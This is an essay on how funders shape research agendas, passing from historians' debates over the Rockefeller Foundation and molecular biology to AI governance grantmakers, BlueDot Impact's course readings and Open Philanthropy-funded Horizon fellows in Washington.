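Four historians replied in the same journal in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques and had also defined which problems counted as molecular biology. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was as central as Abir-Am claimed. He had already argued that by organising grants around certain problems, the foundation changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. Ditta Bartels considered whether the policy had succeeded, and Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling. Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the foundation's philosophy for its practice. Its officers may have believed that physics could explain life, but in her view they turned this belief into a plan for investing in techniques.

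Some of the disagreement comes from the term "molecular biology" itself. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, says Weaver was the first to use it for a broad research programme, but the programme of 1938 differed from the discipline of the 1960s. One can therefore hold both that Weaver changed biochemistry and that he had little to do with the later discoveries about genes.

García Deister tests the argument on one of those discoveries. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Jacob had been studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, and Monod had been studying how bacteria make enzymes. They had no common problem to solve until they noticed that their results looked alike, although historians have often treated the model as the solution to a fundamental problem that the foundation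 had identified in advance. The foundation had supplied Monod's department with equipment in the mid-1950s, so it helped make the discovery possible without choosing the question. This fits Abir-Am's account better than Fuerst's or Yoxen's, but it is only one case, and by then government money had largely displaced foundation money.

### What letters can show

Historians can sometimes use archives to determine whether scientists had already planned their work before Weaver called on them, which publication counts cannot reveal. If a chemist's letter from March describes a study of minerals, the officer's diary records a visit in April, and the chemist's June application is about proteins, this sequence is good evidence that the visit influenced the proposal. However, a diary gives only the officer's side, and an officer may take credit for an idea the scientist already had.

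Pauling's case shows why the order of events matters. The foundation was already supporting his X-ray studies in chemistry around 1930. In 1945 he and Beadle asked it for $6 million over fifteen years to work on the central problems of biology. His interests had plainly broadened, and Weaver claimed him as a success, but we cannot tell from these two dates who persuaded whom. Pauling and Beadle also influenced the foundation. According to García Deister, who draws on Kay, research on proteins took a central place in the foundation's programme after their application.

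Most of the evidence in Kohler's 1976 article comes from the foundation's own files, and he quotes no scientist who describes changing a plan after talking to Weaver. Such files show what the officers wanted and how they argued with the trustees. They show much less about scientists who guessed what Weaver liked and adjusted their proposals before meeting him, or who never approached him. The older biochemists may have applied and failed, or never applied. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes that historians dispute whether the foundation's policies concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research. Abandoned lines of research are especially hard to assess because nobody knows what they would have produced.

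Historians cannot know how biology would have developed without Weaver. Spoehr's programme would have included enzymes, vitamins and photosynthesis, so some of the same chemistry might have entered biology through the study of plants. Physicists were already interested in living matter, and government and industry were paying for molecular biology on a larger scale by the 1950s. The new techniques might have spread anyway, perhaps several years later and through different laboratories.

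The foundation's influence is easier to see in a later programme, because so little work existed beforehand. When the foundation began funding rice biotechnology in 1984, nobody had made a DNA map of rice or shown that the plant could take up new genes. The Rockefeller Archive Center says the foundation convinced some reluctant but well-qualified laboratories to take on the work. Researchers had a map by 1988 and had genetically altered the plant by 1990, and more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the programme ended in 2000. This account of the programme's success comes from the foundation's own archive, and rice was an obvious crop to study once the tools existed. But if that account is right, the foundation persuaded some laboratories to study questions they were not already pursuing.

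## Grantmakers as strategists and advisors in AI governance

Warren Weaver had most of his influence before a grant began, while he and a scientist were still deciding what the project would be. Grantmakers in AI governance also work on proposals with applicants, but many keep advising the grantee afterwards, suggesting new projects, finding staff and recommending the organisation to other donors. The same person may later assess the renewal application.

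*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, including grants for AI governance. Hazell expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million each.

Julian Hazell, who announced Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals in 2024, spent two and a half years on the funder's AI governance team before leaving in early 2026 to join the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. He guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees on strategy, introducing people to each other and talking to other funders. He wrote his essay to attract more grantmakers, which is also the purpose of *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose primary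 funder is Coefficient Giving. Both naturally present the job as valuable, but they also openly discuss how a grantmaker's power distorts conversations with grantees.

### Changes to a proposal

When an application passed the first two stages of the governance call, Coefficient Giving introduced the applicant to the grant's investigator. The applicant could then "clarify and evolve the proposal in dialogue with the grant investigator" and settle a final budget. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the proposals the team funds often get "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator".

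According to Hazell, a grantmaker can shape a project by commenting on the applicant's theory of change, asking for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, changing the length of the grant, suggesting a post the applicant hadn't considered, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones. 80,000 Hours adds that a grantmaker may fund only part of the work, or offer to fund the same team for a different project. A milestone that names a particular study is close to explicit direction, but most of these changes are not.

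Suppose a think tank asks for $600,000, half for a study of how governments buy AI systems and half for a study of how companies report AI accidents. The funder's investigator says she could recommend the same total with $500,000 of it for the accident study. The think tank's director can refuse, but he doesn't know whether his original budget is still on offer. If he agrees, the study of government purchasing loses two-thirds of its money even though no one objected to it.

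The investigator may not be expressing her own view. She has to persuade someone else to approve the grant, and Hazell says explaining good projects to busy senior people is a big part of the job. Donors' firm preferences sometimes rule out work a grantmaker would like to support. This wasn't a huge issue for Hazell, but he knows others for whom it was a much bigger problem. An applicant who hears a suggestion often can't tell whether it comes from the investigator, her manager or the donor.

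A typical grant in Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity work now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder made this change to speed up decisions, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could disagree with an investigator's taste.

### Advice to someone who needs a renewal

After making a grant, a grantmaker may talk to the grantee as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of the help has little to do with research questions. One grantmaker found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive, and another arranged media training for a researcher whom journalists had begun to call. Advice about priorities is harder to separate from the next funding decision. In its governance funding call, Coefficient Giving told earlier grantees to contact the investigator who had handled their most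 recent request, so they could well be seeking guidance from the same person they had to convince to fund them again.

Grantmakers know that this affects how people hear them. Hazell warns that a poorly worded email "can carry more weight than you intend". 80,000 Hours tells grantmakers to make sure grantees don't mistake passing thoughts for conditions of funding.

A grantee may act on a grantmaker's suggestion even if she thinks it probably isn't a condition of funding. Suppose a grantmaker tells the director of a small think tank that a study of chip smuggling "could be interesting". The director has other plans, and she estimates that disrupting them to do the study would cost the equivalent of $100,000. Her next grant would be worth $2 million. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the remark was really a condition, in which case ignoring it would lower her chance of renewal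 by 30 percentage points. Her expected loss from ignoring it is 0.2 × 0.3 × $2 million = $120,000, which is more than the study would cost her, so she does the study. If other donors would replace half of any grant she lost, the expected loss would be $60,000 and she would keep to her own plans.

Grantees can also take too little notice of a grantmaker's feedback. 80,000 Hours heard several stories from grantmakers who had tried to tell a grantee that its work was disappointing, but the grantee was still shocked when they didn't renew the grant. Politeness probably explains some of this. A softened warning sounds much like a casual suggestion, so the grantee has to guess which it is.

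The advice that Coefficient Giving mentions most often is to be more ambitious. It says its grantmakers encouraged Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, to bring it bigger plans. They then recommended $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, up from less than $9 million a year over the previous four. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI. It may have wanted to do this all along and lacked only the money. But if one donor pays for most of an expansion, that donor will be harder to replace at the next renewal, and its later suggestions will count for more.

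### Projects that start with the funder

Grantmakers also supply ideas. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, as saying that grantmakers "elicit" proposals as well as evaluate them. Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by writing calls for them or pitching research agendas to promising researchers.

Some suggestions go to organisations that already exist. Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety. He thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, would be well placed to run one on practical policy skills, and suggested that it do so. According to 80,000 Hours, IAPS had considered the idea before, but Hazell's advice and a grant from Coefficient Giving led it to go ahead. This is partly selection, since he picked an organisation that was already interested.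 But IAPS did change what it was doing, and the advice and the money came from the same person.

In another case the advice concerned which problems to work on. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied to Muehlhauser's post described how a colleague worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security. Heron has since started new programmes that address those problems. The colleague may have contributed badly needed knowledge of the field, but by helping to write the shortlist, the funder also helped decide what people would study.

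Proactive grantmaking, which Muehlhauser and Hazell call active grantmaking, begins before anyone applies, when staff have to decide what the field lacks. Hazell's questions at this stage include which threats matter most, whether American policy needs people more than European policy or information security does, which organisations do the best work, and what nobody is doing. Even at a funder with ten years of experience, he says, spending a week on an area that colleagues had never properly investigated can reveal exciting opportunities. What one grantmaker chooses to read that week can therefore help determine whether a new organisation is founded.

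The next step is recruitment. 80,000 Hours mentions a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. If staff pitch a project to ten possible founders and one accepts, that founder probably agrees that the project is worthwhile. Nobody has had to give up a belief, but the founder may have given up a different project. One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who had done some incubator work, objected that it is hard to pass on a vision and hard to find someone talented who isn't already doing something equally good.

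A founder recruited this way may also find it awkward to disagree later. The founder can negotiate at the start, but two years on may have ten employees and a plan to drop the problem the funder wanted solved. The grantmaker who assesses the renewal might be the one who chose that problem.

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) proposes separating ideas from the people who carry them out. An ordinary applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to run it. In proactive grantmaking, busy grantmakers do the first two jobs and have to know someone suitable to run the project. Kim points to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that invites project ideas even from people who don't want to run them. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and helps find a leader and donors. This lets more people supply ideas, though the think tank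 still chooses which ones to develop.

### Talking to other donors

Grantmakers can affect an organisation's chances with funders other than their own. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving is advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. A grantmaker's recommendation can help a grantee become less dependent on Coefficient Giving. The prospect of a recommendation also gives the grantee another reason to stay on good terms with the grantmaker.

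The alternatives to Coefficient Giving are far smaller. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people who spend a month or two looking into organisations and then direct millions of dollars, according to a commenter who sometimes recommends grants for it. He wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Muehlhauser replied that most of the new staff time on his team would probably go to strategy and proactive grantmaking, not to responding to applications. He also said he knew of specific information that made him doubtful about some of that fund's grantees. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving share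 what it knew.

If funders shared their assessments of applicants, they would avoid some bad grants, especially where a grantmaker knows about misconduct that an applicant has hidden. But their judgments would also be less independent, and an applicant whom one funder had misjudged might be unable to get funding elsewhere. Temporary recommenders have less time to learn about an organisation and less opportunity to become its long-term adviser.

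### Boards, jobs and conflicts of interest

A grantmaker who joins a grantee's board has a duty of loyalty to the organisation while also working for the funder that decides whether to support it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* therefore discourages staff from serving on the boards of grantees or potential grantees, though it allows this under certain conditions. The funder suggests that staff act as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

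An observer usually has no vote, which removes most of the legal difficulty but less of the influence. If the board is choosing between two research programmes and the observer remarks that one looks stronger, the directors know that she works for the funder. Grantmakers can also shape boards from outside. Alex Lawsen, a senior programme officer at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a "decent amount of targeted headhunting, especially for board roles". Small organisations often struggle to find good board members, so they may welcome this help, but they may end up with directors whose views resemble the funder's.

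Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. EA Funds runs several grant programmes, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy was matching donations to it. In 2023 EA Funds took steps to become more independent, and its head arranged to meet a board member from outside Open Philanthropy instead of Zabel.

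People also move between grantmakers and other organisations in the field. A former Coefficient Giving employee wrote the 80,000 Hours guide in 2026 and discloses the connection at the start. One man who worked at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, until February 2024 was also a grant manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected an application from CAIP that March, and he told CAIP's director that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising to him. A grantmaker's experience inside an organisation can therefore hurt its chances of funding as well as help them.

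Coefficient Giving requires investigators to list relationships that could affect their grants, including relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. Its legal team may recommend telling the people who approve the grant about a relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft rules, published as *Request for Feedback*, were more permissive. They required a fund member to withdraw over a romantic relationship with an applicant if it was current or had ended within the past year, but over relatively few other conflicts. The fund planned to compensate by being very open about conflicts.

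Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and grantees in August 2017, partly because some disclosures seemed to infringe on people's privacy unnecessarily, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Outsiders therefore can't check how often an investigator withdraws, though the internal rules may work well.

These rules also deal with private interests, such as money, family and friendship. A grantmaker who conceived a project, recruited its founder and now has to judge its results may have no such interest, but she has a reason to want her idea to succeed. A second investigator would be a sensible precaution here too.

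### A refused applicant's criticism

Jason Green-Lowe was executive director of CAIP, which Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund had all refused to fund. CAIP had ceased operations by the time he finished *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his 2025 series of posts about the field's priorities. He therefore had a personal stake in the question, but he could also cite the refusals as evidence.

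Green-Lowe complained that funders judged proposals informally. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for its governance call but said it weighed them holistically. When it turned CAIP down, it praised the group's thinking on policy, doubted its political aptitude and gave no scores. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A written rubric in those competitions might award up to eight points for providing the promised number of homes and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI funders to score proposals similarly, but to be able to overrule the score if they explained why.

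He also argued that grantmakers favoured research over advocacy because most of them had been researchers. To test this, he reviewed the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at the five largest institutional funders. He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five unclear cases, ten people with a little political experience and fifteen with mainly research backgrounds. He counted each unclear case as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each person with a little political experience as 15% of an advocate, with three of those ten also counting as half a researcher each. This gives 5 advocates (1 + 2.5 + 1.5) and 19 researchers (15 + 2.5 + 1.5).

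The ratio depends heavily on the five unclear cases, as the table shows. Only the first row is Green-Lowe's own estimate.

| Treatment of the unclear cases | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half researcher, half advocate | 19 | 5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| All advocates | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
| All researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 to 1 |

Researchers outnumber advocates on any of these counts, though Green-Lowe included recent graduates among the researchers. He estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate. It is much less clear that the funder's staffing explains its funding, because a funder that already preferred research would also hire people who understood it. Open Philanthropy mentioned another possible reason when it refused to fund CAIP. CAIP was the kind of American non-profit that can lobby extensively, and money for such groups is scarce because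 their donors get less favourable tax treatment.

Green-Lowe sent drafts to the funders, who corrected factual errors and misunderstandings. He thanked them but said that their comments did not change his main argument. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria, and Green-Lowe answered with examples of foundations that publish scoring rubrics. Another grantmaker feared that fixed targets would encourage gaming. Advocacy groups that got points for meetings with Congress, for example, could arrange hundreds of useless ones. A third pointed out that public complaints about a lack of political experience could make it harder to recruit people who had it.

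One reader also disputed Green-Lowe's claim that funders could not find out whether governance grants had worked until it was too late. Green-Lowe conceded that he had been "speaking too loosely" and said that success could be measured with deliberate effort, for example by counting edits to bills and endorsements in Congressional press releases. Another reader expected that funders who thought well of CAIP but couldn't support it themselves would have recommended it to other donors, and took their apparent silence as a sign that they did not think well of it. The funders may have had other reasons for saying nothing.

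### The case for giving advice

Green-Lowe's main grievance was that funders had told him too little. He said he would have changed CAIP's work, or turned down the job, if he had known at the start what they expected. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, also complained of limited engagement from Open Philanthropy and said it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. If an adviser stayed silent to avoid steering grantees, they would still try to work out what the funder wanted, but with worse information.

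Grantmakers also know things that grantees don't. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that a board member sees one organisation from the inside, while a grantmaker might see ten. If two think tanks are each about to spend six months on the same report about export controls, a grantmaker with both proposals may be the only person who can warn them. This kind of advice deserves more trust than advice about how to answer a research question, because grantmakers, according to Hazell, cover many subjects, rarely study one in depth and often have to defer to others.

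Even a grantmaker with a wide view of the field can cause problems by giving several grantees the same advice. Suppose a grantmaker tells ten organisations that nobody is working on AI in the courts, and four of them start a project. The gap is now crowded, and four other topics have lost people. A grantmaker who misjudges the field can therefore cause more mistakes than a single organisation that does the same.

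Formal scoring would not remove this kind of influence. A rubric that gives points for edits to bills encourages every applicant to look for bills to edit, and groups whose work takes longer to show results would lose out, much as slow projects do in biomedicine. A team of researchers might well write a rubric that favors researchers. Numerical scores are also still subjective. The Long-Term Future Fund has scored applications from -5 to +5 and at one point required an average of 2.9, but each score was one person's opinion. A published rubric is useful mainly because applicants and critics can see what the funder rewards and argue about it.

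### Telling advice from steering

Useful advice from a grantmaker can change a think tank's research in the same way as steering. A think tank that drops one study for another may have learned that the second was more important, or it may have wanted its grant renewed, and its director may not be sure which.

Each successful applicant to Coefficient Giving's governance call should have left a dated expression of interest, full proposal and final budget. Comparing these with the investigator's notes would show what changed and who suggested it, but not whether the applicant would have taken the same suggestion from someone with no money to offer.

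Comparing grantees that depend on the funder to different degrees could help show whether they follow its advice because it is good or because they fear losing the grant. Good advice should appeal to an organisation with five donors about as much as to an organisation with one. If the organisation with one donor follows far more suggestions, fear of losing the grant is a likely reason. But new organisations tend to have fewer donors and need more advice, so it would be better to follow the same organisations over time and see whether they turn down more suggestions after they find other funding.

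A funder could also run an experiment in which investigators write down their suggestions for every new grantee. Half the grantees would hear the suggestions from the investigator, and the other half from an outside adviser who doesn't reveal their source, has no say in renewal and never reports back. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second followed the suggestions, the gap of 30 percentage points would come from the investigator's position. Some of that gap might reflect justified trust in a person who knows the field, so the researchers would also need to ask grantees, in confidence, why they agreed.

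What grantees do after a grant ends is also informative. If IAPS kept running its fellowship after Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, that would suggest IAPS had come to value the programme for its own sake. But an organisation that dropped such a programme might just be unable to afford it, so the best cases would be organisations with unrestricted funds.

The easiest evidence to collect would be a record of refusals. A funder could ask its investigators to note each suggestion that a grantee declined and whether the funder later renewed the grant. Grantees who decline advice may be unusually confident or good, so a high renewal rate among them wouldn't prove that refusing is safe for everyone. But the record would still help the director who is wondering about chip smuggling, because she now has almost no evidence for judging how likely it is that a casual remark was a condition.

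## Courses and fellowships that introduce people to AI governance

A grantmaker can only advise people who already have a project or an organisation. Courses and fellowships reach people earlier, often before they have chosen a research question. A newcomer might take a course, read what its organisers assign, win a fellowship, accept a project that a mentor can supervise, publish the result and use it to get a first job. Other people's choices at each step affect which questions get studied, and small preferences can add up.

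Suppose 100 newcomers care most about AI catastrophes and another 100 care most about how public agencies use AI today. All of them go through four rounds of selection, for a course, a fellowship, a first publication and a first job. In each round, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second get through. At the end, 41 of the first group and 13 of the second are left, a ratio of about 3 to 1, although each round favoured the first group by only 4 to 3. The gap would be wider if some of the second group also switched topics to improve their chances.

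### How BlueDot's course began

The non-profit BlueDot Impact runs a free online course that has introduced people to AI governance since the field was very small. BlueDot grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes on its technical safety course.

The courses were first called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The organisers announced the technical course in October 2021 in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) and released a governance curriculum the following month. Anyone could apply, and the organisers paid discussion leaders $1,000 each.

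According to the announcement of the governance programme, *AI Governance Course*, many people were interested in governing transformative AI, but there was "no scalable introduction to the field" that offered enough breadth, depth and career information. The programme combined eight weeks of readings and discussions with a four-week project. From the beginning, its organisers used Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" and accepted the funder's view of which AI mattered most. This looks more like selection than adaptation, because they came from a movement that already worried about such AI.

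### What BlueDot taught in 2023 and in 2026

A participant's copy of the reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, shows an early version of the course in detail. The current version has a new name and six units instead of eight weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, the page for the last unit, also outlines the whole course. The table compares the two versions by the titles of their weeks, units and readings.

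| Topic | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How machine learning works | The whole first week | No unit |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Two weeks | No separate unit, but a summary of the International AI Safety Report |
| Tests, standards and company policies | One week | Most of the first unit |
| Chips and keeping AI from spreading | One week | No unit |
| International agreements | One week | One of five "contested questions" |
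| Slowing AI development | One reading | One of five "contested questions" |
| Models that anyone can download | No reading | One of five "contested questions" |
| Very rapid AI progress and concentrated power | No week | One unit |
| AI in welfare, policing or hiring | No reading | No reading |
| Careers | The last week | The last unit |

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* explained that standards and regulation could reduce extreme risks in countries that adopted them, but other countries would remain a problem. A "cautious coalition" might stay ahead of those countries through export controls on hardware, better information security and immigration policy. It might also grow through treaties, if members could check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. The 2023 course followed this strategy, covering the two approaches in its weeks on chips and international agreements.

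A participant who accepted this strategy would have plenty of research questions, such as how an inspector could tell that a company had trained a forbidden model. One of the readings, by Yonadav Shavit, addressed that question. BlueDot warned that these issues were subject to much uncertainty and debate, and it offered other ideas in week seven, including Katja Grace's case for thinking about slowing down AI. But that week had only 60 minutes of reading, the least of any week.

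The current course allows more disagreement about answers. In one unit, participants argue different proposals against each other, and another covers five contested questions, including when governments or companies should slow AI development and how much control governments should have over AGI. Some readings also challenge common assumptions, such as *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an optional reading on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race listed in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*. The course now has 24 to 30 hours of readings and exercises, compared with about 11.5 hours of core material in 2023.

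BlueDot Impact has become more explicit about its choice of subject. In the FAQ for its *Frontier AI Governance* course, it says the course is about frontier AI and AGI, not corporate compliance or a company's internal rules for using AI. The question also mentioned AI ethics. The course therefore restricts the subject but leaves the answers open, much like Open Philanthropy's call for governance proposals.

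Someone who wanted to study wrongly withheld welfare benefits would have found little relevant material in either version. She would have found more in 2024, when BlueDot broadened the course. BlueDot Impact's (2024) recordings of its readings from that spring included UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the OECD's principles, a White House fact sheet and a summary of the European Union's AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A participant could therefore have come across the topic in a summary of the law, but the course was not built around it.

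### Who wrote the readings

The 2023 list had 40 core entries, counting two OpenAI documents listed together as one and excluding an optional paper and a reading the participant added himself. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote four of them. Three were by Holden Karnofsky, on why AI safety is hard to measure, when to release powerful AI, and what AI companies could do. The fourth was Luke Muehlhauser's list of 12 tentative ideas for US policy. Participants who later applied to his team for a grant had already read his policy ideas.

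Two more entries came from organisations that relied mainly on the same funder. 80,000 Hours produced a guide to China-related careers, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the course's first reading, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad*, in 2020. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019.

BlueDot, which depends on philanthropic money, wrote 11 entries itself. People who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that Open Philanthropy also supported, wrote three others: Lennart Heim on computing power, Ben Garfinkel on cryptography, and Markus Anderljung, with many co-authors at other organisations, on regulating frontier AI. At least half of the 40 entries therefore came from the funder's staff, organisations it supported or BlueDot.

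This is less surprising than it sounds, because if one funder supports 60% of the people who write about a subject, about 60% of readings chosen at random will be by its grantees. To show that BlueDot favoured them, one would need to compare its list with all the good work available, and there is no neutral way to decide what to include. The grantees wrote a large share of the literature if the field is defined narrowly as catastrophic risk from AI, but much less if it includes discrimination, surveillance and labour rights.

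The grantees were also less prominent in the 2024 version. Of 22 readings that BlueDot recorded that April and May, seven were by governments or international bodies. Karnofsky and CSET wrote one each, BlueDot's staff wrote two, and two came from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. These recordings cover only part of the course, so the drop from half to about a quarter is approximate.

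The content of a reading probably matters more than who paid for it. Buchanan's triad of algorithms, data and computing power is a clear introduction to modern AI for people without a technical background. It also encourages readers to ask which of the three a government could control. The natural answer is computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. A course that began with someone who was refused a loan by an algorithm would lead to different questions, even if it then assigned the same laws as a course that began with the triad.

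### Dafoe's agenda and the parts that courses used

An early research agenda can also affect what newcomers study, because it lists questions before there are many answers to read. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) had this role. Dafoe, a political scientist, founded GovAI, which was then part of Oxford University. His agenda divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and ideal governance, meaning the institutions people would want if they could cooperate well.

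Dafoe expected AI to reach superhuman ability in strategically important areas within decades. His summary of the consequences that worried him starts with job losses and inequality, followed by a world market dominated by a few companies, stronger totalitarian governments and instability between states. Someone who started from the first two could have spent a career studying wages and taxes.

The course used a narrower selection. One version assigned the agenda's sections on international security and ideal governance. In the 2023 reading list, the agenda appeared among the "additional proposals" in week seven, and no core reading had a title about jobs or inequality. Course organisers have to leave out most of a long document, so this isn't evidence that anyone objected to the economic questions. But newcomers who knew the agenda only through the course would have had a narrower idea of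 the field than Dafoe did.

The omission of economics ended in 2024, when BlueDot added a McKinsey report on AI and growth and a World Economic Forum report on good outcomes such as more fulfilling jobs and shorter working hours. By then ChatGPT was in wide use, which made economic questions hard to ignore.

### Copies of a syllabus

Other teachers have reused BlueDot's reading list, so its choices have reached many people who never took BlueDot's course. Michelle Nie taught a course at Sciences Po in Paris in June 2024 and designed slides and activities to accompany the 2023 curriculum. She published them as *AI Governance* for other teachers to copy and adapt. Harvard's student AI safety group modified BlueDot's list, and BASIS, a student group in Berkeley, then based its 2025 policy fellowship on Harvard's syllabus. The fellowship's first full week still began with a video on neural networks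 and *The AI Triad*, both of which were in BlueDot's first week in 2023.

Copying BlueDot's reading list saves volunteers a lot of work, and a student who has to teach a seminar next month may have no better option. But several courses can then look independent even though one group chose most of the readings. BlueDot can revise its own list, as it did in 2024, while a copy may keep the old readings for years.

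Some courses also use BlueDot's governance course as a requirement or a benchmark. The organisers of the *Canadian AI Policy Course*, for early-career professionals, want applicants with a solid understanding of AI risks, and consider that anyone who has completed BlueDot's course meets the minimum. They don't expect policy experience. A civil servant who has regulated hospital software for ten years might therefore have to do more to show that she understands AI risk than a graduate who has spent a few weeks on BlueDot's readings.

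The overlap is only partial. An MIT student group kept the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation in its 2026 session, *AI Governance & Liability*, but added a California law and Carnegie Endowment reports on Chinese policy and American state laws. Most of the session's readings are still about the most advanced AI systems.

### A fellow's first project

After a course, a fellowship gives newcomers time to produce their own work. BlueDot encourages this step. By August 2026, the last unit of its course listed fellowships and other programmes. It also offers small grants for projects and for people changing careers.

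GovAI runs fellowships of about three months, in which each fellow does a research project with a supervisor. Suppose a new fellow wants to know how often welfare software makes mistakes. Her supervisor knows little about welfare law but has several unanswered questions about AI chips, along with the data and contacts to answer them. She has twelve weeks, so she would be sensible to study chips instead.

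The fellow's choice can affect her later work even if she meant it to be temporary. Her paper becomes the writing sample she sends to employers, her supervisor becomes her main referee, and both make her look like a specialist in chips. The funder had influenced her choice earlier by paying for an organisation whose researchers knew about chips. No one told her to drop her original question, and her supervisor may have been willing to help with it.

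Unlike the established scientists Myers studied, this fellow gives up little by changing topic now. But after a few years of work on chips, she would have to start again if she returned to welfare, and chips might then be as hard to leave as any other speciality.

Graduates of such programmes can also carry their questions into government. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people who understood the technical side of governance. 80,000 Hours reports that many came from non-profits and had first gained experience in fellowships or research programmes that depended on grants. A philanthropic funder can therefore influence what officials study years later, when a government pays their salaries.

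### Horizon fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made it well known, reporting that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, the money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows.

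The fellows worked closely with the people writing AI laws. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at the RAND Corporation and CSET. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements.

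Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. Politico suggested that this concern applied to Horizon's fellows because of Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior people at the funder had personal ties to Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board.

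Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even early on, when Horizon's founders were its consultants. He added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that many of the funder's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

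An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 complicates these replies. It described a fellowship that would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview. When Politico looked, Horizon's website no longer had the phrase about shared interests. Both sides may be right, since the selection panel may never have asked about anyone's beliefs, but someone interested in police use of AI could have read the description and decided not to apply.

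Politico gives stronger evidence of where the fellows worked than of what they changed. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. One fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research, and the committee later hired that person full-time. The host offices chose these tasks, so the fellows had less control over their questions than a think tank researcher would. They still had some influence, because a busy senator may rely on the one person in the office who understands the technology.

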